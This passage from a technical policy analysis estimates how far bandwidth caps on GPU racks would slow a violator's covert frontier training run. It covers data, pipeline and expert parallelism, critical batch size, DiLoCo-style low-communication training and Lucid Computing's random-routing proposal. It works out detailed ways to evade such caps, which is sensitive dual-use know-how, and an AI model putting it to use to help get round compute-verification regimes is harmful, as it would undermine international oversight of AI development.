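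A violator facing a cap would instead shard the model among the GPUs inside each pod, where the links are fast, and send only gradients between pods. The 670 GB/s figure is therefore a better basis for a cap than 2 TB/s.

### Why tensor and expert parallelism stay inside the pod

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the traffic for each of the four ways of dividing the work as a total for the whole cluster in one training step. In the table, P is the number of parameters, b is the global batch size in tokens, and L is the number of layers. The width w is the number of activations one layer passes to the next for each token, and f is the larger width inside a layer.

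| Method | Numbers sent per step, whole cluster |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2 × P × (copies − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism | about 8 × b × L × √(w × f × slices) |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2 × b × w × (stages − 1) |
| Expert parallelism | 2 × b × w × (L − 1) × (1 − 1/groups) |

Every formula except the first includes the batch size. In data parallelism, a developer can double the batch without sending more data per step, which halves the required bandwidth. In the other three, every token adds traffic, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the required bandwidth.

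Suppose a model has Llama's width of 16,384 and about 100 layers, with eight GPUs sharing each layer. Tensor parallelism then requires each GPU to receive 11.5 MB per token, according to the version of the formula for a small number of slices. At the speed of the Llama run, this averages 15 GB/s per GPU, compared with 1 GB/s for the gradients (own calculation). Most real models need more, because they combine partial results twice per layer, while the formula treats each layer as a single block. The chips also can't delay this traffic, because the next layer needs the results.

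If eight pods split this model's layers, each pod would have to receive the same 11.5 MB per token. Under a cap of 1 Gb/s, the eight pods together could process about 11 tokens per second, whereas the Llama run processed 2.6 million per second (own calculation).

Expert parallelism does about as badly. The formula in the table is for models that send each token to one expert per layer, but DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to nine. At DeepSeek's numerical precision, a token produces about 11.5 MB of traffic in the forward pass alone. If the experts were all in other pods, a cap of 1 Gb/s would again limit each pod to about 11 tokens per second (own calculation). Neither method needs to be considered when setting any plausible cap, because data parallelism makes much better use of a slow link.

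Pipeline parallelism sends far less data per token because it transfers data only between stages, so it is the realistic choice for a model too large for one pod.

### Overlap

The pods can start sending gradients before they have computed them all. The backward pass goes through the layers from last to first, and each layer's gradient is ready as soon as the chips have finished with that layer, so the pods can send it while they compute the next one. If the pods update the parameters in slices, the new parameters for the first layers can also arrive before the others, and the next forward pass can begin while the pods are still sending the rest.

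If communication overlaps perfectly with computation, the slowdown factor is the bandwidth needed divided by the cap, or 1 if that ratio is less than 1. In practice, developers can't overlap quite that much of the communication, because the backward pass is only about two thirds of the arithmetic and, if a pod processes its share of the batch in portions, the gradients are complete only during the last portion. Lucid Computing and Scher and Thiergart both assume perfect overlap, which favours the violator.

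Assuming that chips send data while they compute makes little difference under a strict cap. This overlap at best halves the time, when sending and computing take equally long. At 1 Gb/s, the reference run would be about 5,360 times slower with perfect overlap and 5,361 times slower without it (own calculation). Both figures are far above 440, the slowdown beyond which a single pod working alone would be faster.

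Much looser caps would also stop this kind of training. The reference run would be 100 times slower at 54 Gb/s per pod and 440 times slower at 12 Gb/s. Scher and Thiergart propose a switch whose fast position allows 400 Gb/s per pod, and even that would make the run 13 times slower (own calculation). Real racks avoid this slowdown by having dozens of 400 Gb/s connections.

### Why the batch cannot grow without limit

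Larger batches would reduce these bandwidth requirements. If each pod processed a hundred times as many tokens before sending its gradient, it would need a hundredth of the bandwidth. But beyond a certain size, larger batches waste most of the extra computation.

A gradient calculated from one batch is an estimate of the gradient for all of the training text. With few tokens, the estimate is noisy, and a larger batch makes it more accurate. Once the estimate is good enough, further tokens barely change the update. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), Sam McCandlish and colleagues called the size at which this starts to happen the critical batch size. They proposed that a step with batch b reduces the model's error by

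largest possible reduction / (1 + critical batch / b).

At the critical batch size, a training step achieves half of the largest possible reduction in loss. With a batch ten times as large, it achieves 91%, so ten times the computation gives 1.8 times the progress. The critical size varied between tasks, from 20 examples for a small image model to more than 10 million for the largest task.

McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size from the noise in the gradients, but this method doesn't work well for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly on two models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They took saved versions of each model from different points in its training, trained each version for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably worsen the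 result. The noise-based estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. Developers can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them during training. With this schedule, Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly better result.

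The critical batch size seems to depend much more on the amount of training text than on the size of the model. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters at many batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which reaching a given result takes 20% more tokens than with small batches. It hardly changed when they enlarged the model but kept the amount of text the same, and it rose with roughly the square root of the amount of text. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports the same pattern from newer experiments.

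*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the result of Zhang and colleagues as a formula in tokens:

critical batch = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47.

Lucid Computing's version of the reference run uses 40 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 57 million tokens per batch, close to the 64 million assumed here (own calculation). This is a long extrapolation, because the largest experiments of Zhang and colleagues used about 25 billion tokens, less than a thousandth as many. Merrill and colleagues studied models with a training budget of 600 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 8 million tokens per batch, about half of what they measured. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality at 2 million tokens per batch in a test with 10.4 billion tokens, for which the formula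 gives 1.2 million. Both results suggest that the formula's estimates are somewhat low. But if the levelling-off at 17 million tokens also holds for much longer runs, the true limit for the reference run is well below 64 million.

The critical batch grows with the amount of text, which slightly weakens the two implications of the bandwidth formula. A violator who halves the size of a dense model can train it on twice as much text with the same computation. The critical batch is then 1.4 times as large, and the run needs 28% less bandwidth. Larger runs can also use larger batches, but the batch grows too slowly to offset the faster computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch grows with the sixth root of total computation, and they cite a more optimistic estimate close to the cube root. A run ten times as large as the reference run, in the same 90 days, would need 6.8 times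 the bandwidth by the first estimate and 4.7 times by the second (own calculation).

A violator under a cap might still use batches far above the critical size, accepting the waste because its chips would otherwise be idle. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of steps needed falls towards a minimum as the batch grows, and that at their critical batch size it is six times that minimum. Under a strict cap, each step takes as long as the transfer, whatever the batch size, so larger batches could make the run at most six times faster than at the critical size. The violator's best choice is to enlarge the batch until the computation takes as long as the transfer, which gives the slowdowns in the last column (own calculations, for a dense model with a critical batch of 64 million tokens).

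| Cap per pod | Slowdown with 64 million tokens per batch | Slowdown with the best batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 13 | 3 |
| 100 Gb/s | 54 | 10 |
| 10 Gb/s | 540 | 90 |
| 1 Gb/s | 5,400 | 890 |

The last column also shows how many times as much training text and computation the run would use. At 10 Gb/s, the violator would have to train on 3,600 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. It would surely have to repeat the same text many times, and repeated text improves a model less than new text does, so the real slowdown would be greater.

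By this estimate, a cap of about 9 Gb/s per pod would slow ordinary data-parallel training by a factor of 100, even if the violator could choose any batch size. The main risk to this estimate is a better training algorithm. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that second-order methods, which also use information about how the gradient changes, could greatly increase the critical batch size if anyone made them practical for large models. Researchers have tried to do this for years without success. A tenfold increase in the critical batch size would lower the cap needed for the same slowdown to about 0.9 Gb/s.

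## How much bandwidth training needs when copies rarely communicate

Larger batches save bandwidth only up to the critical batch size. A violator can save far more by exchanging results less often. In low-communication training, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends a single summary of those steps that is no larger than one gradient.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It builds on older methods that average separately trained copies from time to time. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe how a round works. All pods begin with the same parameters. Each pod trains its copy on its own text for H local steps, in the ordinary way and over its fast internal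 links. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it began with. The result has one number per parameter and serves as a gradient for all H steps together. The pods average these differences and use the average to update the old parameters:

new parameters = outer update (old parameters, average difference).

Every pod then loads the new parameters and starts the next round.

If the outer update only subtracted the average difference, the new model would be the plain average of all the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. This helps even with a single copy, when there is no traffic to save. Charles and colleagues trained a 2.4-billion-parameter model this way, and its loss (average error in predicting the next token) was 0.4% lower than with ordinary training.

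Each pod also keeps the running averages of its own gradients between rounds. These averages contain twice as many numbers as the model, so sending them too would triple the traffic.

The drawback of DiLoCo is that the copies drift apart during the local steps, because each learns from different text. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, give a bound for a simplified version of the method. The average squared distance between two copies is at most

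2 × (learning rate)² × gradient noise × H,

so doubling H allows twice the squared distance. How much drift a model can tolerate is a matter for experiments.

### Smoothing and hiding the traffic

In its original form, DiLoCo sends nothing for H steps and then sends the whole model at once while the chips wait. This reduces the total traffic but not its peak. Streaming DiLoCo (Google DeepMind, 2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 fragments and H = 24 in a successor to that method. Each pod sends one fragment at every step, so each fragment is sent once every 24 steps. The fragments are nearly equal in size, which keeps the traffic almost constant. A violator who does this no longer needs bursts, so it hardly matters whether the cap applies at every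 instant or to an hourly average.

The pods can also keep computing while a fragment travels and apply the result a few steps late. Douillard and colleagues allowed a delay of two steps. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports that Streaming DiLoCo showed negligible harm with a delay of up to five steps.

LACCO hides a whole round of communication by keeping two versions of the model and training one while the results of the other are being sent. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues timed it on four workers with a model of 500 million parameters and H = 30. The local steps took 51.6 seconds. Over links of 0.5 Gb/s, the exchange took 49.4 seconds, so a round of ordinary DiLoCo lasted 101 seconds and a round of LACCO 54. At 5 Gb/s, the exchange took 5.3 seconds and LACCO was 7% faster. The measured exchange times fit data divided by bandwidth. If the workers sent 32-bit numbers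 around a ring, each had 24 Gb to send, which takes 48 seconds at 0.5 Gb/s (own calculation).

Hiding a whole round lowers quality, but only slightly with a good method. LACCO's loss was 0.9% higher than DiLoCo's at 134 million parameters and 0.2% higher at 500 million. The simplest approach, which applies every average one round late, raised the loss by about 5% at both sizes.

Decoupled DiLoCo also makes the exchange asynchronous, so no pod has to wait for a slower one. A central program on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever pods are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to pods that have processed more tokens. In a test on two types of chip, the asynchronous version kept the cluster doing useful work 100% of the time, compared with 84% when it waited for every pod, and scored about the same. Asynchrony also makes a run harder to disrupt, because if inspectors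 disconnected a few pods for a day, the others could continue. It doesn't reduce the amount of data exchanged.

Taking away the central server wouldn't stop such a run either. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues also tried having each worker average its copy of the model with that of one randomly chosen partner. Each round of this roughly halves the squared disagreement among the copies, and each worker sends and receives only one model's worth of data, as it would with a server. The researchers tested this method combined with other kinds of averaging on models of up to about a billion parameters.

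### Compressing the exchange

Simple rounding can shrink each number in the difference to about 4 bits before the model gets much worse. When Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters, rounding these numbers from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, while rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32% and to 1 bit by 83%.

SparseLoCo, the method of *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), goes further by leaving most of the numbers out. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. They divided the difference into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which comes to

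64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter,

or 18 times less than 4 bits. Each participant stored whatever it hadn't sent, including the rounding error, and added 95% of it to the next round's difference. Large omissions therefore got through eventually, which probably explains why 2-bit values worked here and failed in the other experiment.

This saving applies only to sending. Each participant in the Covenant run downloaded every other participant's update, so with 20 participants, each received about 4.2 bits per parameter (19 × 0.22). With 440 pods, each would receive 96 bits per parameter. A server could add up the updates first, but 440 pods sending values for different parameters would together cover almost every parameter, so the total would no longer be sparse (own calculations). The server could compress the total again before returning it, but the Covenant run didn't test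 this. If a cap applies in each direction, 4 bits per parameter is therefore the better-supported assumption for a large run, and 0.22 bits is a possible improvement that a cautious verifier should plan for.

### The reference run

Two changes turn the formula for ordinary data parallelism into one for low-communication training. The pods exchange data once every H steps, and they use fewer bits per number:

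bytes per second = (total / active parameters) × bits per number × C / (48 × global batch × H).

C is again the speed of the whole cluster in operations per second. With 16-bit numbers and an exchange at every step, each pod in the reference run needs 670 GB/s for a dense model. Exchanging only once every 100 steps (H = 100) divides this by 100, and using 4-bit numbers divides it by another 4, leaving about 1.7 GB/s. The table gives results for several values of H, always with 4-bit numbers and a batch of 64 million tokens. The sparse model has 15 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. We calculated all the figures ourselves, assuming perfect overlap.

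| Model | H | Needed per pod | Slowdown at 1 Gb/s | Cap for a slowdown of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 24 | 7 GB/s | 56 | 70 MB/s (560 Mb/s) |
| Dense | 100 | 1.7 GB/s | 13 | 17 MB/s (130 Mb/s) |
| Dense | 500 | 0.34 GB/s | 2.7 | 3.4 MB/s (27 Mb/s) |
| Sparse | 100 | 25 GB/s | 200 | 250 MB/s (2 Gb/s) |
| Sparse | 500 | 5 GB/s | 40 | 50 MB/s (400 Mb/s) |

A cap of 1 Gb/s per pod makes ordinary data-parallel training impractical but slows DiLoCo much less. At H = 100, training a dense model that fits in one pod takes 3.3 years instead of 90 days. At H = 500 it takes eight months, which a determined government might well accept. If a server could also compress the returned average to 0.22 bits per parameter, each pod would need only 92 MB/s at H = 100. The 1 Gb/s cap (125 MB/s) then wouldn't slow the run at all, and slowing it 100-fold would require a cap of about 0.9 MB/s, or 7 Mb/s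 (own calculation).

Scher and Thiergart proposed 1 Mb/s per pod on the assumption that a violator could cut its traffic by a factor of 10,000. Exchanging 4-bit values every 500 steps (H = 500) cuts traffic by a factor of 2,000 compared with exchanging 16-bit values at every step. The Covenant run used H = 30 and cut its uploads by a factor of about 2,200 (own calculation). The assumed reduction is about five times what this large run achieved for uploads, which is a sensible margin for a limit that should last for years.

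Douillard and colleagues also calculated bandwidth requirements for a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres with one-second steps. Ordinary data parallelism needs 198 Gb/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gb/s with 16-bit numbers and 0.84 Gb/s with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit version thus needs 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism. Setting H = 24 and using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers accounts for a factor of 96 (own calculation), and most of the rest seems to come from better overlap between communication and computation. With five-second steps, all three requirements are about a fifth as large, as the formula predicts.

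They also trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips spread across the United States. Training was about as fast as with the same method in a single data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same distances was at least 10 to 20 times slower. They call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

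### What the methods cost in quality

These savings had little effect on model quality in tests by Douillard and colleagues. They compared Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on dense models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, using eight copies and H = 24. At 9 billion parameters, the average score on seven text benchmarks was 68.0 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 67.8 with data parallelism. On seven image benchmarks, the averages were 55.3 and 56.2, respectively. When they trained the 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the differences were 0.3 points or less. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters also did about as well under both methods.

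That is good evidence for eight copies with frequent exchanges. The method's developers ran the tests themselves, but Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, who compared DiLoCo with a method of their own, also found no meaningful difference between DiLoCo and data parallelism at 500 million parameters and four copies. Douillard and colleagues cite a contrary result by Acker and colleagues (2025), whose version of DiLoCo produced a worse model than ordinary training, and further training didn't close the gap. A violator therefore can't be sure of good results, although a well-funded one could afford to tune the method.

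Charles and colleagues measured how the loss depends on model size and the number of copies, with H = 30 throughout. They tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each combination. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training at 35 million parameters but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. By the trend in their data, about a quarter more computation would make up for the 1.1% (own calculation). With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and, as they had predicted, also did better at 4 and 10 billion. They also found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches, which would further reduce the bandwidth it needs.

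Training with infrequent communication seems to work less well with more copies. When Kopyshevskiy and colleagues increased the number of copies from 2 to 16 for a model with 134 million parameters, the loss rose by 6.9%. They kept the total batch size and the other settings the same, so each copy processed very little text per step. Better tuning might have reduced the loss.

Douillard and colleagues identified one reason for the decline and partly fixed it. The differences from separate copies point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of M of them is about √M times shorter than each one. With 440 copies it would be 21 times shorter (own calculation). Their fix, averaging the lengths and directions separately, raised the average text score with 16 copies from 52.7 to 54.5. Eight copies scored 54.4, so the decline had disappeared on text, but on images 16 copies still scored 33.6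 against 37.6 for eight.

Fewer experiments cover large values of H. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 local steps with only a small drop in quality. When Kopyshevskiy and colleagues tested training with four copies, the loss was almost the same for every H from 10 to 30 and then rose. At H = 75 it was 1.9% higher than at H = 30. They didn't adjust the other settings for each value of H, and the increase would probably have been smaller if they had.

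### Training over the internet

Internet-based projects offer a different kind of evidence because their participants actually have slow connections. Distance alone doesn't rule out ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could use it to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Low-communication methods are for those who can't get such links.

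An early replication, *OpenDiLoCo*, trained a model across two continents and four countries and cautioned that the method suits only some situations. Prime Intellect, a US company, then used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a dense model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 participants, each with eight H100 GPUs, exchanged results as 8-bit numbers every 100 steps (H = 100). They trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then, according to Lidin and colleagues, spent 8.3 minutes on the exchange, so the chips computed 82% of the time. If they used a ring, each participant sent and received at about 300 Mb/s during the exchange (own calculation).

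The Covenant run trained a model seven times larger and spent much less time waiting. It had up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, and anyone with the right hardware could join. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then took an average of 70 seconds to exchange results, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

The link speeds that Lidin and colleagues give, 110 Mb/s for sending and 500 Mb/s for receiving, are inconsistent with those 70 seconds. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to send at 110 Mb/s. Perhaps the limit applied to each GPU, or the real links were faster. The volume of data is more reliable. Each participant sent 2 GB and received up to 37 GB per round, which averages 12 Mb/s out and 240 Mb/s in (own calculations).

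Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%, and LLM360 K2, with 65 billion parameters, scored 65.5%. Covenant did worse than both on some tests of common sense. It scored only 61.1% on MMLU in an earlier evaluation in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, and a final phase of training on higher-quality data may explain part of the later gain. The training texts also differed, so the scores can't isolate the effect of slow links, but they make a large loss of quality unlikely.

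Other methods have done less well. Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 1.2 trillion tokens with a method that compresses the gradients but exchanges them at every step. Lidin and colleagues report that the model's first version scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

All of these runs are far smaller than the reference run. Covenant took about 4.8e23 operations, roughly a two-thousandth of 1e27. A single rack of the reference run could have done all of that training in 19 days without sending data to other racks (own calculation). Epoch AI found that internet-based training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest runs overall. It expects chip supply rather than bandwidth to limit further growth, because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. That limit does not apply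 to the owner of 440 capped racks, who already has the chips and is held back only by the slow links.

### From 20 copies to 440

The experiments above differ most from the reference run in the number of copies, since none used more than 20 at a time. Epoch AI infers from Charles and colleagues' data that using eight copies instead of one wastes a third of the computation, so the run needs 1.5 times as much. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the computation by 1.5 again, 440 copies would need 3.3 times as much as one copy (own calculation). This extrapolation is rough because the extra computation shrinks for larger models, and nobody has tested whether it keeps growing at the same rate with hundreds of copies.

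A violator could avoid much of this penalty by using fewer pods. At 1 Gb/s and H = 100, transfers determine how long the run takes, and the chips in all 440 pods are idle more than nine-tenths of the time. A run on 33 pods with the same total batch would finish just as quickly, because each round of computing would take as long as the transfer. By the same extrapolation, 33 copies need about twice as much computation as one, and 33 is only slightly more than the experiments tested (own calculation). The number of copies is therefore a weak reason to expect DiLoCo to fail under a cap.

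The violator could also keep all its pods busy by making them compute for longer between exchanges, for example by raising H. For a dense model with a trillion parameters, a 4-bit exchange takes 4,000 seconds at 1 Gb/s, and the reference run completes about 1,340 steps in that time. With H = 1,340, the cap would therefore cause no waiting. This value is almost three times the largest H in the experiments above, and Kopyshevskiy and colleagues measured a higher loss even at H = 75. Such a large H would probably reduce the model's quality somewhat, but there is no good basis for estimating by how much.

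Developers could also reduce the slowdown by enlarging the batch. If the relation between batch size and training steps that Zhang and colleagues measured for ordinary training also holds for DiLoCo, the best batch size reduces the slowdown at 1 Gb/s and H = 100 from 13 to about 3, but the run would need three times as much text and computation. To slow such a run by a factor of 100, the cap would have to be about 2.8 MB/s (23 Mb/s) per pod instead of 17 MB/s (own calculations). A very large batch might work less well with a large H, since both reduce how often the copies can correct each other. But a cap of 17 MB/s leaves no margin for either a very large batch or a large H.

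### Sparse models and the need for a full copy

A cap must be low enough to stop dense models as well as sparse ones. Sparse models need 15 times the bandwidth of dense ones in the table, which suggests they are easier to stop. Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo works for small sparse models, so the extra traffic is the main difficulty. A violator can avoid that traffic by training a dense model. It would give up the computation that a sparse model saves, but under a strict cap it has computation to spare.

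DiLoCo also requires each pod to hold a complete model and everything needed to train it. If the pod is a rack of 72 GPUs, this limits the model to between 0.9 and 1.7 trillion parameters. The pod also has to store the old parameters to calculate the difference, and SparseLoCo has to store the part of the difference it didn't send. Both can stay in CPU memory most of the time. Lidin and colleagues swapped the unsent part with other training data that the GPUs didn't need during the exchange.

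A dense model of this size would have to process between 100 and 185 trillion tokens to use the 1e27 operations of the reference run. Lucid Computing's version uses 40 trillion. The violator would have to find several times as much text or repeat what it has, and would end up with a smaller model than it would choose without the cap. But training on more tokens allows larger batches, which would reduce the bandwidth needed by a quarter to almost a half, according to the formula for critical batch size (own calculations).

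The memory limit is much more serious for a sparse model. If a model of 1.7 trillion parameters used only a fifteenth of them for each token, it would need about 1,500 trillion tokens to reach 1e27 operations (own calculation), far more than a sensible run would use. The sparse rows in the table therefore apply in practice to larger pods. If a copy fills several racks, as in Lucid Computing's example, a cap on bandwidth in and out of each rack would force the copy to send its activations, as well as its gradients, over the slow links.

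## Splitting one model across capped pods

A single rack of 72 GPUs can train a model of at most about 1.7 trillion parameters. To train a larger one, a developer has to split each copy of the model across several racks. Under a bandwidth cap, the only practical way to do this is pipeline parallelism, with one pipeline stage in each pod.

### The traffic between stages

For each token, the activations that a stage passes on contain one number for each unit of the model's width, so at two bytes per number they take 2 × width bytes. The gradients that come back are the same size. A pod in the middle of the pipeline has a neighbour on each side. For every token, it sends activations to one and gradients to the other:

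bytes sent per second = 4 × width × tokens per second.

It also receives the same amount.

In August 2026, Lucid Computing worked through an example using its model with 60 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active. The model has a width of 16,384, and training one copy takes 480 TB of memory, so it needs 36 racks. Without a cap, the racks would together process 432,000 tokens per second. Each rack in the middle of the pipeline would send about 66 KB per token, or 28 GB/s (own calculation).

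Lucid Computing chose a cap of 1 Gb/s per rack by estimating what inference needs. This cap lets through 125 MB/s, enough for about 1,900 tokens per second, so the run is about 226 times slower (own calculation). Lucid Computing gets 220 because it averages the traffic over all 36 racks, and the first and last racks have only one neighbour.

In ordinary training, 28 GB/s of pipeline traffic would be a small addition to the 360 GB/s of gradients that each of these racks has to send. Low-communication training cuts the gradient traffic by a factor of hundreds or thousands but doesn't reduce the pipeline traffic. Larger batches don't reduce it either, because every token still has to cross every boundary. The activations are therefore the main obstacle for a violator who already uses DiLoCo.

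No rack can train this model alone, so the slowdown can exceed a factor of 440, the maximum for a model that fits in one pod.

### Why a larger model needs less bandwidth, up to a point

Pipelines help the violator more as the model gets wider. In each layer, the number of parameters and the computation per token grow with the square of the width, while the data sent per token grows only in proportion to the width. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law, because multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, while sending the result means sending only n² numbers. If a standard layer has 12 × width² parameters, training does about 18 × width operations in that layer for every byte that a middle stage sends (own calculation).

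Ryabinin and colleagues tested this with V100s, an older type of GPU, each serving one stage over a 500 Mb/s connection. With layers the size of those in BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, the GPUs were busy only 18% of the time. This rose to 32% with a width of 4,096 and to 82% with GPT-3's width of 12,288. Adding a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, about that of a connection between continents, lowered the last figure to 60%.

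They then used 400 cheap T4 GPUs to train a model for about four weeks, sending activations as 8-bit numbers. The model had 1 billion parameters but reused its layers so often that it took as much computation as one with 13 billion. Its loss fell about as fast as in ordinary data-parallel training on 128 A100s.

These results don't carry over directly to capped racks, because a rack has 72 much faster GPUs behind a link capped at 1 Gb/s. In Lucid Computing's example, each stage does about 10 million operations per byte sent, but a rack could do 2.3 billion operations in the time it takes to send one byte under the cap (own calculation).

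The square-cube law also stops helping the violator once the pods are full. A larger model then needs more racks, and each rack still does the same amount of computation per token. But a wider model sends more data per token, so each rack needs more bandwidth. If the racks stay full and the same share of parameters is in use, doubling the model's width doubles the bandwidth each rack needs (own calculation).

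*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on internet-based training by the company Pluralis, argues the opposite, that the bandwidth needed for a given amount of computation falls as models grow. Its analysis keeps the number of layers per stage fixed or lets it increase, so a stage of a wider model needs more memory. This assumption is reasonable when participants can buy larger machines, but not under an agreement that limits the memory of each pod. For a pipeline, limiting memory is nearly as important as limiting bandwidth, since a pod with half the memory holds half as many layers and has to send twice as much data for the same computation.

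### Random routing

Lucid Computing adds random routing to the bandwidth cap. Users' requests would reach the pods only through a router that picks a pod at random from a group of at least 100, and pods couldn't contact each other directly. It hardly matters which pod answers a user's question, but in a pipeline, the activations from one stage are useful only to a pod that holds the next stage.

The SWARM method of Ryabinin and colleagues also picks pods partly at random, but only from those that hold the right stage, whereas Lucid Computing's router picks from all pods. If one pod in 36 holds the right stage, a message reaches a useful pod once in 36 attempts on average. The other 35 copies take up the incoming bandwidth of pods that can't use them. Outgoing answers aren't randomised, so the penalty applies only to incoming data.

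The share of pods that can hold a given stage equals the memory of one pod divided by the memory needed to train the whole model. Lucid Computing's formula is therefore

slowdown = tokens per second per pod × 2 × (stages − 1) × bytes per crossing / (share of useful pods × cap).

The tokens per second are the rate at which one pod could process tokens without a cap, which is 12,000 in the example. A crossing transfers 2 × width bytes, or about 33 KB, unless the violator compresses the activations.

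With 36 racks per copy, random routing raises the slowdown from 220 times to about 7,800 times. If the violator also uses the racks' CPU memory, a copy fits in 16 racks, and the slowdown is about 1,500 times. Compressing the activations to a quarter of their size lowers that to about 370. Lucid Computing rounds this to a conservative floor of about 350 and gives central estimates between 1,000 and 10,000. With a 350-fold slowdown, a secret fleet of 10,000 racks would need about four years for a run that 440 uncapped racks could do in three months.

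With only 16 racks per copy and fourfold compression, the cap alone would slow training by a factor of about 24. Random routing accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 16 (own calculation), so the floor isn't simply the 220 from the cap plus a small addition for routing.

### How far to trust the estimate

Lucid Computing says that an AI research tool, a "Claude/Fable Deep Research analysis", generated the appendix with these figures. Lucid reports no outside review, and it has neither built the design nor had anyone try to defeat it. The appendix describes its results as engineering estimates and its argument about random routing as heuristic.

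The formula does give 220, 370, 1,500 and 7,800, so the main arithmetic is correct, but one supporting figure appears to be wrong. The appendix puts DiLoCo's gradient exchange at about 2 MB per token and treats it as negligible, even though the pipeline sends only 2.3 MB per token across all its boundaries. The appendix's other assumptions imply that the exchange is about 0.3 MB per token (own calculation), which is small compared with uncompressed activations but matters once the violator compresses them.

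The assumptions affect the result more than this slip does. The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so raising the cap to 10 Gb/s would lower the minimum slowdown from about 350 times to 35 times. The slowdown also depends on how much larger the violator's model is than the models the pods can serve. Lucid Computing assumes that the pods can serve a model of 6 trillion parameters and that the violator wants one ten times larger. If the model were only twice as large, with the same width and the same share of parameters in use, four racks could hold a copy and the minimum slowdown would fall to about 74 times (own calculation).

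The violator could also choose a dense model. One with 4 trillion parameters would need as much computation per token as the sparse model but would fit in three racks. For a width of 35,000, the formula gives a 27-fold slowdown from the cap alone and a 64-fold slowdown with random routing, before any compression (own calculation). The model might well be worse than a sparse one with 60 trillion parameters, but the run would still use 1e27 operations. Lucid Computing doesn't claim that the cap would stop this run, because its estimates cover only models too large for one pod to serve.

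The most important weakness is that random routing may add little or nothing if the owner of the data centre can influence which pods share a router. Lucid Computing estimates that the slowdown would then be about 90 to 220 without compression and as little as 25 with it. The auditor therefore has to assign pods to routers at random and reassign them regularly.

Lucid Computing suggests that even weekly reassignment would be a large burden on a violator. It estimates that a pod would need 30 to 70 hours to reload its part of the model through the cap. At that rate, weekly reassignment would make the run less than twice as long, but daily reassignment would leave no time for training (own calculation). Each pod's storage also needs a declared limit. In the formula, doubling a pod's memory halves the number of stages and doubles the share of useful pods, which cuts the slowdown to about a quarter.

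### Compressing the activations

Lucid Computing assumes that a violator can compress activations by a factor of four, or eight at the extreme. It bases this on *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Compression with Guarantees* (2022), which introduced AQ-SGD. This method shrank activations from the usual 16 bits per number to between 2 and 4 while fine-tuning models with 1.5 billion parameters, and made training over slow networks up to 4.3 times faster. It compresses how much the activations have changed since the model last saw the same example, rather than the activations themselves. This suits fine-tuning, which goes through a small set of examples several times, but not pretraining, in which a model sees most of its text once.

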